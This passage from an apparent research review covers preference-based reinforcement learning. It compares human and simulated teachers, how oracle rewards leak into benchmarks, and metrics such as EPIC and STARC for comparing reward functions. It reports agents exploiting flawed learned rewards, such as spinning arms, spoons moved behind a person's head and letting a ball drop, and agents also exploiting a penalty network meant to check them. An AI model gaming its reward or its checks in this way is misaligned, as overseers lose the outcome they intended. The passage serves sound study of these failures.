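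Researchers can also leak the reward when they tune an algorithm. Lee and colleagues optimised every algorithm's settings separately for each B-Pref task, presumably by checking which settings gave the best oracle scores. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, since all of them get the same help. But someone teaching a backflip has no oracle score to tune against, so benchmark results probably overstate how well these algorithms would work on the first attempt at a new task. The 2017 experiments have less of this problem because the researchers took most settings from earlier work on ordinary rewards.

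### The 2017 results

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks. Hopper, Walker, Cheetah, Swimmer and the four-legged Ant had to move forward, Reacher had to move its arm to a target, and the other two tasks were to balance a single pendulum and a double pendulum. With 700 comparisons from a simulated teacher, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight.

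Agents trained on 1,400 comparisons did slightly better on average than agents trained on the oracle reward itself. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit for any behaviour that usually comes before high reward. Giving credit for intermediate steps is called reward shaping.

Depending on the task, 700 human comparisons were as effective as between 350 and 700 simulated ones. Contractors made the comparisons for six of the tasks, and an author made them for Reacher and Cheetah because time was short.

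Ant was the exception, as human teachers did significantly better than the simulated one. The contractors judged the robot first on whether it was standing upright, and then on how fast it moved to the right. The oracle reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful to the agent. The contractors were therefore teaching a somewhat different goal from the one the oracle reward measured, and this led the agent to score higher on the oracle reward.

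The Atari games were harder. Ibarz and colleagues later listed scores for six of the seven games with a simulated teacher. The table shows the approximate scores and how they compare with training on the game score.

| Game | 3,300 comparisons | 5,500 comparisons | Compared with training on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | equal or close |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | equal or close |
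| Q*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | eventually close, but slower |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | eventually close, but slower |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | never equal |
| Space Invaders | not listed | not listed | never equal, but often passes the first level |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | both learn poorly |

In most games, human comparisons worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones, or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 human comparisons worked about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be because people made mistakes, different contractors judged the same game differently, or contractors worked at uneven rates, so that too many comparisons came from the same stage of training. The clearest failure was Q*bert, where the agent trained on human comparisons never finished the first level.

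In Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than those trained on simulated feedback or the game score, because the human teachers rewarded progress towards overtaking. But it only matched an agent trained on the score with deep Q-learning, another standard algorithm, so the size of its advantage over training on the score depends on the baseline.

Because each human result comes from a single run, the small differences between human and simulated teachers could easily be luck. The differences in Ant, Enduro and Q*bert are more convincing because they are larger and, at least in Ant and Enduro, have a clear mechanism.

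### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

A teacher that always picks the clip with the higher oracle reward is unrealistically reliable. B-Pref therefore uses a simulated teacher with five adjustable weaknesses. For each pair of clips, it works as follows:

1. If both clips have a total oracle reward below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, the teacher skips the pair.
2. If the two totals differ by less than $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it declares a tie.
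3. Otherwise it picks a clip at random, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability of preferring the first clip is

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (G^1 - G^2)}}, \qquad G^i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} \, r(s^i_t, a^i_t),$$

where $r$ is the oracle reward and $H$ is the number of steps in a clip.

4. With probability $\epsilon$, it reverses its answer.

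The number $\beta$ controls how reliably the teacher detects differences, and lowering $\gamma$ below 1 gives later steps more weight. With $\gamma = 1$, every step counts equally. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about two-thirds of the weight and the first step almost none.

Lee and colleagues defined six teachers, each with at most one weakness:

| Teacher | Changed setting | Effect |
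|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | always prefers the higher total |
| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | often errs when the totals are close |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}} > 0$ | skips pairs in which both clips are poor |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}} > 0$ | declares ties between similar totals |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | pays most attention to the end of the clip |

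The thresholds for skipping and ties are each a tenth of the current policy's average reward per clip, so they rise as the agent improves. If the agent averages 400 points over 1,000 steps, a 50-step clip averages 20 points, and both thresholds are 2. Once the agent averages 900 points, both are 4.5.

The same $\beta$ can describe a careful teacher on one task and a careless one on another. On the Control Suite, a 50-step clip can earn at most 50 points. On Meta-World, where rewards go up to 10 per step, a 25-step clip can earn 250. If two clips differ by 1% of the maximum, a teacher with $\beta = 1$ prefers the better one 62% of the time on the Control Suite and 92% of the time on Meta-World. Poor results with this teacher can therefore reflect different amounts of simulated human error on different tasks.

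Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and their updated version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE did better on most of them. Both algorithms learned fairly efficiently from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often performed poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers, which give wrong answers.

In later experiments by Cao and colleagues, PEBBLE succeeded on Button-press 72% of the time with a Stoc teacher, while an agent trained on the oracle reward succeeded 99% of the time. With 10% of answers wrong, another method had reached only 16%. The two experiments used different algorithms and training lengths, so they don't prove that random mistakes are worse. There is still reason to expect it because, as Cao and colleagues point out, a Stoc teacher errs mainly on close pairs, whereas a Mistake teacher gets obvious pairs wrong as often as close ones, and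 no reward function can explain those answers.

More surprisingly, the Skip and Equal teachers were sometimes more useful than the perfect Oracle teacher, notably on Quadruped. Perfect answers can mislead the network when two clips are almost identical, because the Oracle teacher still has to prefer one, and training then widens the gap between their predicted rewards. If the teacher marks the clips as a tie, the network correctly learns to give them about the same reward.

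The simulated teacher that Driss and colleagues used could not mark two clips as tied and answered at random when they were close, which made most algorithms perform worse. Close pairs therefore seem to help or harm training depending on whether the teacher can report that they are close. This is a good reason to give human teachers a key for ties.

Like the perfect teacher, all six B-Pref teachers base their answers on the oracle reward. Their answers can be careless, short-sighted or hesitant, but they never reflect a different goal for the robot. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that no single weakness may describe real people, and suggest combining several. A teacher with combined weaknesses would still have the right goal, but imperfect judgement.

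*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) is similarly cautious about simulated feedback, listing three ways in which it differs from human feedback: people give less precise answers, answer fewer questions, and make errors. The experiments simulated only the errors. Performance declined gradually as errors increased, which gave the researchers some confidence that their method would work with people, but they named tests with real human answers as the next step.

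### Where people and simulated teachers disagree

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues compared human and simulated teachers using the same games, demonstrations and algorithm. The human teachers, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, did better than the simulated teacher only in Beamrider, probably because they rewarded useful intermediate steps. Results were similar in most other games, but the human teachers did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

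The contractors gave wrong answers 5 to 10% of the time. To measure the effect, the researchers trained agents with simulated teachers that made mistakes at various rates. Error rates of 5 to 10% did little harm in most games, so mistakes alone don't explain the results in Pong and Breakout. The same rates were very damaging in Montezuma's Revenge, where the contractors also penalised deaths that the game score ignores.

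In those two games, the contractors seem to have taught a different goal, because they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The resulting reward sometimes made it worthwhile to let the ball drop, since the restart offered an easy hit. A contractor who wanted the agent to play well would presumably not have wanted this, so the low score reflects a real failure. But the failure began with preferences that differed from the oracle reward, and B-Pref's teachers cannot reproduce such a difference.

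In games that are hard to explore, where people should have had an advantage, the contractors' attempts to guide the agent led it into reward pits. Presumably the agent could repeatedly collect the reward for moving in a promising direction without arriving anywhere.

Similar guidance worked in Enduro. One likely difference is that catching up with cars tends to raise the score every time, whereas heading for the same door ten times is no better than heading for it once. Simulated teachers give no such guidance, so tests that use them miss both its benefit and its risk.

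Later studies also found that human and simulated teachers give different answers. *Preference Transformer* (2023) warns that tests with simulated teachers can be misleading because the two often disagreed. In one example from AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, the human teacher noticed which way the robot was heading and chose the right clip, but the simulated teacher did not. This fits the finding by Knox and colleagues that people consider where a clip leads as well as the rewards within it.

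The choice of teacher can also change which algorithm looks best. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) tested several algorithms with both simulated and human teachers. Most results were similar, but one existing method that worked well with human answers did much worse with simulated ones. A researcher who had used only the simulated teacher would have rejected it. The paper concludes that the two kinds of answers should not be treated as interchangeable.

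On other tasks, the difference is small. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies from recorded behaviour, using either simulated or human comparisons. Across seven datasets, the average score was 78.6 with simulated teachers and 75.5 with people. On the four Meta-World tasks, where four people from outside robotics gave the human comparisons, the scores differed by less than two points. The largest gap was a fall from 108 to 91 on one of the two datasets for a two-legged walker.

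This pattern is plausible because anyone can see whether a drawer is open, so people and the oracle reward will mostly agree about it, while people have more varied ideas about what good walking looks like. If that explains the results, simulated teachers are a better substitute for people on tasks with a visible end state than on tasks about style of movement. But two walking datasets are too few to be sure, and one hopping dataset showed no such drop.

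### A user study with the return on screen

In the study by Cao and colleagues, the disagreement appears even when people can see the oracle reward. Five volunteers trained a simulated robot arm on Meta-World's window-opening task. Each volunteer received a description of the task and a short practice round, then watched two animations side by side and pressed the left or right arrow key to choose the better one. The clip's total oracle reward appeared above each animation. The researchers told volunteers to use this number only as a reference for unclear pairs, and asked them to avoid ties.

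The limit was 400 comparisons, in batches of 20 after every 10,000 training steps. The 2017 contractors would have taken about 20 to 33 minutes to judge that many. With these comparisons, the method that starts from a rough prior reward learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE over five runs.

The researchers also show pairs where most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return. They explain that a clip can score well and still look clumsy or indirect. The oracle reward for this task depends on how close the hand is to the handle and how far the window has moved, and doesn't measure whether the movement is smooth or direct. A robot that fumbles with a half-open window can therefore earn more than one whose hand approaches the handle cleanly from a distance.

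This disagreement is more striking because the numbers on screen would normally lead volunteers to prefer the clip with the higher return. But Cao and colleagues don't report how often volunteers disagreed with the oracle reward. They chose the pairs as illustrations, so volunteers may have agreed with it almost every time.

The same numbers weaken the evidence that people can teach the task unaided. When an unsure volunteer followed the displayed return, the answer came from the oracle reward, much as a simulated teacher's would. This also leaks the oracle reward, but through the teacher instead of the environment. A second group of volunteers who didn't see the numbers would have shown how much the numbers affected the answers.

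The researchers then scored the policies by success rate, meaning how often the window ended up open. This score could not show any effect that the volunteers' preference for graceful movement may have had on the robot.

### Oracle scoring in 2025 and 2026

Oracle scoring is still the usual way to test new algorithms. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* noted this about research on robots. The main results for SENIOR, UBP2, SP3O, PB² and the method of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues all came from tests with simulated teachers. These methods are quite different and come from separate groups, though they don't show what percentage of the whole field uses oracle scoring.

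*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) also uses B-Pref's teachers, adapting their weaknesses to users who judge one clip at a time as good or bad. This changes what some of the weaknesses mean. For example, B-Pref's teachers skip a question in response to poor behaviour, but here answers go missing at random because there is no second clip to compare.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) replaces the simulated teacher with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, but still tests the resulting policies on Meta-World. The paper describes Meta-World as widely used in both ordinary and preference-based reinforcement learning.

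Scores on the same benchmark aren't necessarily comparable, because researchers often modify the tasks. *PAWS* used versions of Meta-World with random goals and random starting positions for the robot, and let the agent observe the target's position. It also tested the algorithm from *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, which had beaten its competitors on average in that 2023 paper. With 500 comparisons, the algorithm's success rate on seven of the modified Meta-World tasks ranged from 1% to 32%. An algorithm's rank on one set of tasks may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on another, even when both have an oracle reward.

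Some recent studies do rely on people. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collected real-time feedback from 50 evaluators and converted it into preferences. It reported results for all 50 and separately for the 15 who scored highest on cognitive tests, which shows how an algorithm performs with real differences between teachers. Its baselines included agents trained on expert-written task rewards.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) used 350 human comparisons to train a simulated off-road robot. People also gave reasons for their choices, such as a safer distance from obstacles or a smoother path. Adding the learned reward to the environment's own reward raised the success rate from 67.5% to 77.5% and hardly changed the average path length. But the agent received the environment's reward throughout training, so the experiment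 measures what human feedback adds to a written reward and cannot show whether the agent could have learned the task from human feedback alone.

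## Learned rewards that predict preferences but produce bad policies

Researchers can test a learned reward on held-out comparisons without an oracle reward. However, a reward can predict 97% of these comparisons without capturing what the teacher wants, and an agent that maximises it may behave terribly. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this failure, called reward misidentification, in simulated robots. The learned reward itself is wrong in these cases, whereas in goal misgeneralisation an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward.

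### How maximising a reward moves the agent away from its data

The reward network learns from recorded behaviour, and the held-out comparisons come from the same recordings. Reinforcement learning then searches for the behaviour with the highest learned return, which may not resemble anything in the recordings. If the network greatly overestimates the reward for some rare behaviour, the agent is likely to learn that behaviour. The held-out comparisons don't reveal the error because they hardly include that behaviour either.

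Suppose a robot arm has to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. Let $d$ be the spoon's position in centimetres, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. The reward should be $-|d|$, which is highest at the mouth. If the spoon stays in front of the face in every recording, a network that learns the simpler rule $\hat r = d$ gives the same rewards.

| Spoon position | Correct reward | Learned reward |
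|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| at the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind the mouth | −20 | 20 |

This network would predict every comparison of recorded clips correctly, but an agent trained on it would try to move the spoon past the person's head.

### Three tasks with accurate rewards and poor policies

Tien and colleagues trained robots on three main tasks, and one of the robots made almost this mistake. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

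To get recordings of varying quality, the researchers took a policy trained on the oracle reward and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. They recorded 324 episodes, and a simulated teacher compared every pair without error, giving 52,326 comparisons. They then held the learned reward fixed and trained a new agent on it for a million steps. The table shows averages over three runs, with test accuracy measured on 1,770 comparisons from 60 other episodes.

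| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In Reacher, the agent folded its arm and spun very fast. Rotation speed happened to correlate slightly with high reward in the recordings, so the network learned a small positive weight for it. This hardly affected predictions on the recordings, where the arms spun much more slowly, but the new agent spun so fast that the small weight produced a large reward. The network had correctly ranked recorded episodes with a folded arm below episodes that reached the target, but none of those folded arms spun nearly as fast as the new agent's.

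The Feeding agent moved the spoon towards the person's head and sometimes behind it. In most recorded attempts, the spoon had approached from the front, so the network had learned to reward the signed difference in position instead of the distance. In Itch Scratching, the network again rewarded the signed difference, along with movement in two of the arm's joints. The agent kept the tool near the itch while turning the last section of the arm in a circle.

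Such results could also come from poor optimisation, where the learned reward is fine but the agent fails to find a good policy. To rule this out, Tien and colleagues calculated the learned return of both policies. In Reacher, the spinning policy had a learned return of 45, while the policy trained on the oracle reward had 3.4. The figures were 277 and 124 in Feeding, and 16.6 and 10.3 in Itch Scratching. The bad policy had the higher learned return in all three tasks, so better optimisation of the learned reward would not have favoured the good policy.

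The same check had a different result for Half-Cheetah, the two-legged runner. With the largest dataset, the agent trained on the learned reward succeeded 33% of the time, against 86% for the agent trained on the oracle reward. But the oracle-trained agent also had the higher return under the learned reward, 816 against 191, so the learned reward was adequate and the reinforcement learning had failed. The researchers think the reward was adequate because the task is simple. The oracle reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the network's inputs.

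More comparisons helped in Feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. Success in Itch Scratching never exceeded 1.3%. In Reacher, success rose from 4% to 10%, but the average oracle return fell from −13 to −43. At the pace of the 2017 contractors, answering 52,326 comparisons would take 44 to 73 hours, though these comparisons used whole episodes, which take longer to watch.

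### What makes the problem more likely

Irrelevant inputs gave the Reacher network more misleading correlations to learn. The oracle reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the action, but the network also received joint angles and rotation speeds. When Tien and colleagues removed all the irrelevant inputs, the policy performed much better, and the more of them they left in, the worse it performed. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in Feeding, because the network misused an input the robot needs, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

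Imperfect feedback also harmed the policy more than the reward's test accuracy suggested. The researchers tried several of B-Pref's imperfect teachers. One erred mainly on close pairs and gave wrong answers only about 3% of the time, and another skipped pairs in which both episodes were poor. With both teachers, the reward was at least as accurate on held-out comparisons as with a perfect teacher, but the policy was far worse. One reward with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to a worse policy than another with 98.5%.

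B-Pref had found that skipping poor pairs sometimes helped. The results may differ because B-Pref's agents kept supplying new clips during training, whereas this dataset was fixed, so skipping pairs permanently removed information about bad behaviour.

The reward network also has to observe whatever the teacher's answers depend on. In another Feeding experiment, the researchers hid information about the food from both the policy and the reward network. An agent trained on the oracle reward still succeeded 99% of the time, since the oracle reward depended on whether food reached the mouth. An agent trained on the learned reward succeeded only 4% of the time, bringing the spoon close to the mouth but spilling the food. When the reward network could observe the food, the success rate was 97%. This is much higher than the 60% in the main results, possibly because of a larger reward network, which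 helped in Feeding when there were enough comparisons.

Itch Scratching was difficult even with all the relevant measurements and a perfect teacher. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since its last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network did not learn this combination from the separate measurements. Performance improved greatly once the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched correctly, but programming that input means writing most of the reward function.

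### Diagnosing a low score

Researchers can check for each of the four causes of a low score that Ibarz and colleagues listed:

| Possible cause | Possible check |
|---|---|
| The reward doesn't fit the comparisons | Measure prediction errors and plot learned against oracle reward |
| The agent doesn't maximise the learned reward | See whether a better policy also has a higher learned return |
| The teacher makes mistakes | Train with simulated teachers that make mistakes at a similar rate |
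| The teacher wants something other than a high oracle reward | Compare rewards learned from people and from a simulated teacher |

None of the four causes explains the Reacher result. The reward fitted the comparisons, the agent maximised it, and the simulated teacher made no mistakes and had no other goal. The reward was wrong only about behaviour missing from the comparisons. The first cause would cover this case only if it included behaviour that the agent discovers later.

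For the first check, Ibarz and colleagues plotted the total learned reward against the total oracle reward for many stretches of play. The points form a straight line if the two rewards agree up to a shift and a change of scale. With simulated teachers, the rewards agreed reasonably well in most games, especially over stretches of 1,000 steps. They agreed less closely over 25 steps, partly because comparisons don't show how much better one clip is. A teacher gives the same answer whether the two clips' total rewards are 10 and 11 or 10 and 100.

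With human contractors as teachers, the learned and oracle rewards agreed poorly in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors disliked deaths, which made the agent passive. In Q\*bert, their answers did not distinguish between recolouring one tile and two in a short clip, but the learned and oracle rewards agreed well over 1,000 steps.

Prediction error can also make a reward look worse than it is. Enduro had the highest ratio of error to the lowest achievable error, at more than four to one. The simulated teacher always chose the clip with more points, even when the difference was a single point, and the reward network couldn't predict those choices. But the network had learned to penalize crashes, which was enough for the agent to play well.

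### Training a new agent on a frozen reward

The plots cover only agents that had trained alongside the reward. To test the reward on other behaviour, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward from the best simulated-teacher run in each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though it had the complete reward from the start, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games the learned return kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the reward network wrongly scored highly.

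McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied such failures using Half-Cheetah and a simulated teacher. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of comparisons, from a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. At each setting they trained ten rewards, then five new agents on each reward. More practice made the original agents better and the new agents worse.

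McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that this happens because the comparisons include too few clips of poor running. An agent that practises longer between rounds becomes competent sooner, so most of the clips show good running. The reward network then learns little about how a beginner should improve, and a new agent starts as a beginner. They did not find the same effect in small grid worlds. If they are right, discarding old comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues did for Atari, could make a reward less useful for training new agents.

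In one of the grid worlds, an agent earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original agents rarely left that room, so the reward network had little data on the outer room and wrongly gave some places there higher rewards than any inside. When new agents were trained on a single network's rewards, almost as many did much worse than the originals as did much better. When they were trained on the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original. The five networks made different errors, so averaging lowered the highest of the mistaken rewards. The original agents did about equally well in both cases, so their scores did not show that the averaged reward was safer to reuse.

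### Does continued feedback repair the reward?

These experiments freeze the reward, whereas the usual method keeps updating it. With updates, when the agent starts to exploit a mistake in the reward, the exploit appears in new clips, the teacher rejects it, and the network learns to give it a lower reward. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only in runs with a frozen reward, and concluded that online feedback effectively prevented it in Atari games. The endless Pong rallies of 2017 also support this view, because they resulted from gathering all the comparisons at the start.

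Even with online feedback, Ibarz and colleagues saw the game score drop temporarily while the learned reward rose, especially when the teacher made mistakes. Someone teaching a robot to backflip has no game score to check. If they stopped training during a similar drop in performance, they would have a worse policy with a higher learned reward, and would have to notice the problem by watching the robot.

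Tien and colleagues also tried updating the reward during training. They started with their recorded comparisons and ran 50 rounds. In each round, they recorded ten episodes from the current policy, compared them with each other and with the older recordings, and updated both the reward and the policy. The policies remained poor even though test error stayed very low. They call this a preliminary exploration, and a different schedule might have worked better, but it shows that adding new comparisons doesn't automatically fix a reward.

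Online feedback also corrects the reward only in situations the current agent reaches. This may be enough if the aim is one policy for one environment, since the teacher can keep the policy and discard the reward. It isn't enough for reusing the reward to train a robot with a different body or a stronger learning algorithm. McKinney and colleagues argue that if a method's reward can't train new agents, the method has learned a policy and the reward was only an aid. They recommend testing more learned rewards by training new agents on them.

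### Comparing reward functions without training a policy

Retraining an agent to test a learned reward takes time, and a bad result might come from the learning algorithm instead of the reward. A good result can also hide an error in the reward. Suppose a person ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A as intended, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst outcome. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and proposes measuring the distance between the learned and oracle rewards directly.

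Simply subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work, because rewards with very different numbers can produce the same behaviour. Rescaling a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does potential-based reward shaping, which gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and changes the reward to

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The agent gains by moving to a state with high $\Phi$ and pays for it on the next step. Over a long episode the added terms cancel, except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which no policy can change.

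The measure, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes any shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s', A, S') - R(s, A, S') - \gamma R(S, A, S')\big].$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. The distance then depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards:

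$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}.$$

It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

For example, suppose a robot is either on or off its charging pad, and $\gamma = 0.5$. The oracle reward is 1 for every step that ends on the pad. The shaped reward adds a shaping term to this, with $\Phi = 2$ on the pad and $\Phi = 0$ off it. The entry reward is 1 for stepping onto the pad and 0 for staying there, so the best policy under it is to step on and off forever.

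| Step | Oracle | Shaped | Entry | Oracle, standardised | Shaped, standardised | Entry, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off to off | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| off to on | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| on to off | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| on to on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

The shaped reward averages −1 over steps that start on the pad and 0 over all steps, so the standardised value of its last entry is $0 + 0.5 \times (-1) - (-1) - 0 = 0.5$. Before standardising, the entry reward looks closer to the oracle because it differs from the oracle in only one row, while the shaped reward differs in three. After standardising, the shaped reward has a distance of 0 from the oracle. The entry reward has a correlation of 0.45 with the oracle, which gives a distance of 0.53.

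Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on rewards for steering a point around a wall to a goal. A reward learned from simulated comparisons was about 0.07 from the oracle reward and trained a new agent nearly as well as the oracle reward did, with returns of −5.6 and −5.2. It also worked after the researchers moved the wall. Two rewards inferred from demonstrations were about 0.6 and 0.8 from the oracle reward, and new agents trained on them earned only −27 and −31. The agents that had trained alongside those two rewards did well, much as in the Atari and Half-Cheetah experiments.

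EPIC also depends on which steps are included in the calculation. The researchers designed a reward called Mirage, which matches the oracle reward except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Its distance from the oracle reward was 0.02 on random movement and below 0.001 on expert behaviour, but 0.40 on a mixture of the two, which covered more of the maze. An agent trained on Mirage earned −30.

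The same problem appeared in Feeding, where Tien and colleagues learned one reward from an inconsistent teacher and another from a perfect teacher. The inconsistent teacher's reward was closer to the oracle reward on the recorded behaviour in the training data, with an EPIC distance of 0.136 against 0.165. But it was further from the oracle on the behaviour that agents reached during reinforcement learning, at 0.164 against 0.130. A researcher who calculates EPIC only on the training data could therefore choose the worse reward.

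### When a small error guarantees a good policy

The regret of a learned reward is the oracle return an agent loses by following the best policy under the learned reward instead of the best policy overall. A small average error in the learned reward doesn't guarantee low regret.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and spinning in place makes up 0.1% of the recorded steps. The oracle reward for spinning is 0, but the learned reward is 1. The two rewards are equal for everything else, where the highest reward is 0.9. The average error over the recorded steps is only 0.001, but the best policy under the learned reward spins forever and gets an oracle reward of 0. If spinning were rarer in the recordings, the average error would be smaller, but the regret would stay the same.

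A guarantee is possible if the data cover every behaviour well enough. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error per recorded step, and suppose that no policy takes any kind of step more than $K$ times as often as it occurs in the data. Then the learned reward misjudges the return of any policy by at most $K\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. In the worst case, it overrates a bad policy by this amount and underrates the best policy by the same amount, so

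$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2K\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the example, a policy can spin a thousand times as often as the recordings do, so $K = 1000$. The return can be at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the bound rules out losing all of it only if the average error $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0005. To guarantee a regret of at most 10% of that maximum, $\varepsilon$ would have to be at most 0.00005. Accuracy on comparisons is weaker evidence than a small $\varepsilon$, because it shows only that the network ranked the totals correctly.

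Gleave and colleagues prove a similar bound for EPIC. It applies to the best policies in worlds with finitely many states and actions:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16 K \lVert R \rVert_2 \, D}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\lVert R \rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the oracle rewards. If that size is 0.5 and no reward exceeds 1, the bound is useful only when $D$ is below $1/(8K)$. This means a distance below 0.125 with perfect coverage and below 0.000125 with $K = 1000$. A second version of the theorem covers continuous worlds if the rewards vary smoothly.

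These are worst-case results, so a reward that fails to meet the conditions may still produce a good policy, as the learned reward in the maze did. But a researcher who knows only the test accuracy can't tell whether it will. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about post-training AI models, where the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large even though the error in the reward stays bounded.

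### Later reward distances

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC's bound measures the loss relative to the size of the rewards rather than the difference between the best and worst achievable returns. If all policies earn similar returns, a loss that is small in absolute terms may be large relative to that difference. They prove that EPIC gives no guarantee on this relative scale.

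Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC metrics. One of them starts by standardising a reward as

$$c(R)(s, a, s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s, a, S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ is the next state that the action actually leads to, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. This removes shaping and also ignores rewards for impossible steps. The next stage divides by the size of the result so that scale doesn't matter, and the last measures how far apart the two results are.

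A STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. For a given environment, it sets upper and lower limits on the worst relative loss, so a small distance is necessary as well as sufficient for a low worst-case loss. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random worlds, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC and for DARD, an earlier distance that accounts for the environment's dynamics.

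According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart in STARC distance, which ranges from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.5 therefore means that two rewards are unrelated.

Measuring the distance accurately is harder on a simulated robot. Skalse and colleagues estimated distances from the oracle reward in Reacher, on a scale from 0 to 2. A shaped version of the oracle reward should have scored 0 but scored 0.90. A reward with an extra, less valuable target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the opposite of the oracle reward 1.71. The order was correct, so the estimates could help someone choose between candidate rewards, but the 0.90 alone would not have shown that the shaped reward was perfect.

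*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) addresses missing data. On a 10-by-10 grid there are at least 10,000 conceivable steps between squares, but a robot that moves one square at a time can take fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's standard form averages over all the conceivable steps. In a small simulation, differently shaped versions of one reward should all have had the same standardised value. They did when every step was available, but the values had a standard deviation of 2.8 when a third of the steps were missing and 7.4 when about three-quarters were.

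The researchers' own distance, SRRD, averages mostly over steps that follow one another in the data. They tested it in settings from grid worlds to StarCraft II, and it was better than EPIC and DARD at recognising which rewards came from the same agent. It takes more computation than EPIC, but it doesn't need the value functions that make STARC hard to compute in large environments.

All these distances need a second reward for comparison. A benchmark provides an oracle reward for this, but a new behaviour such as a backflip has none. Gleave and colleagues suggest training several rewards with different methods or data and looking for a large cluster that agree. This could expose a reward with an unusual mistake, though rewards trained on similar recordings may share the same mistake.

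### Remedies

The failures occur when agents leave the recorded behaviour, so Tien and colleagues tried penalising them for leaving it. They trained a second network to recognise unfamiliar behaviour and subtracted a penalty based on its output from the reward. None of the four penalty strengths they tested, from 0.01 to 10, helped. The agents learned to exploit the second network as well, and performance got worse.

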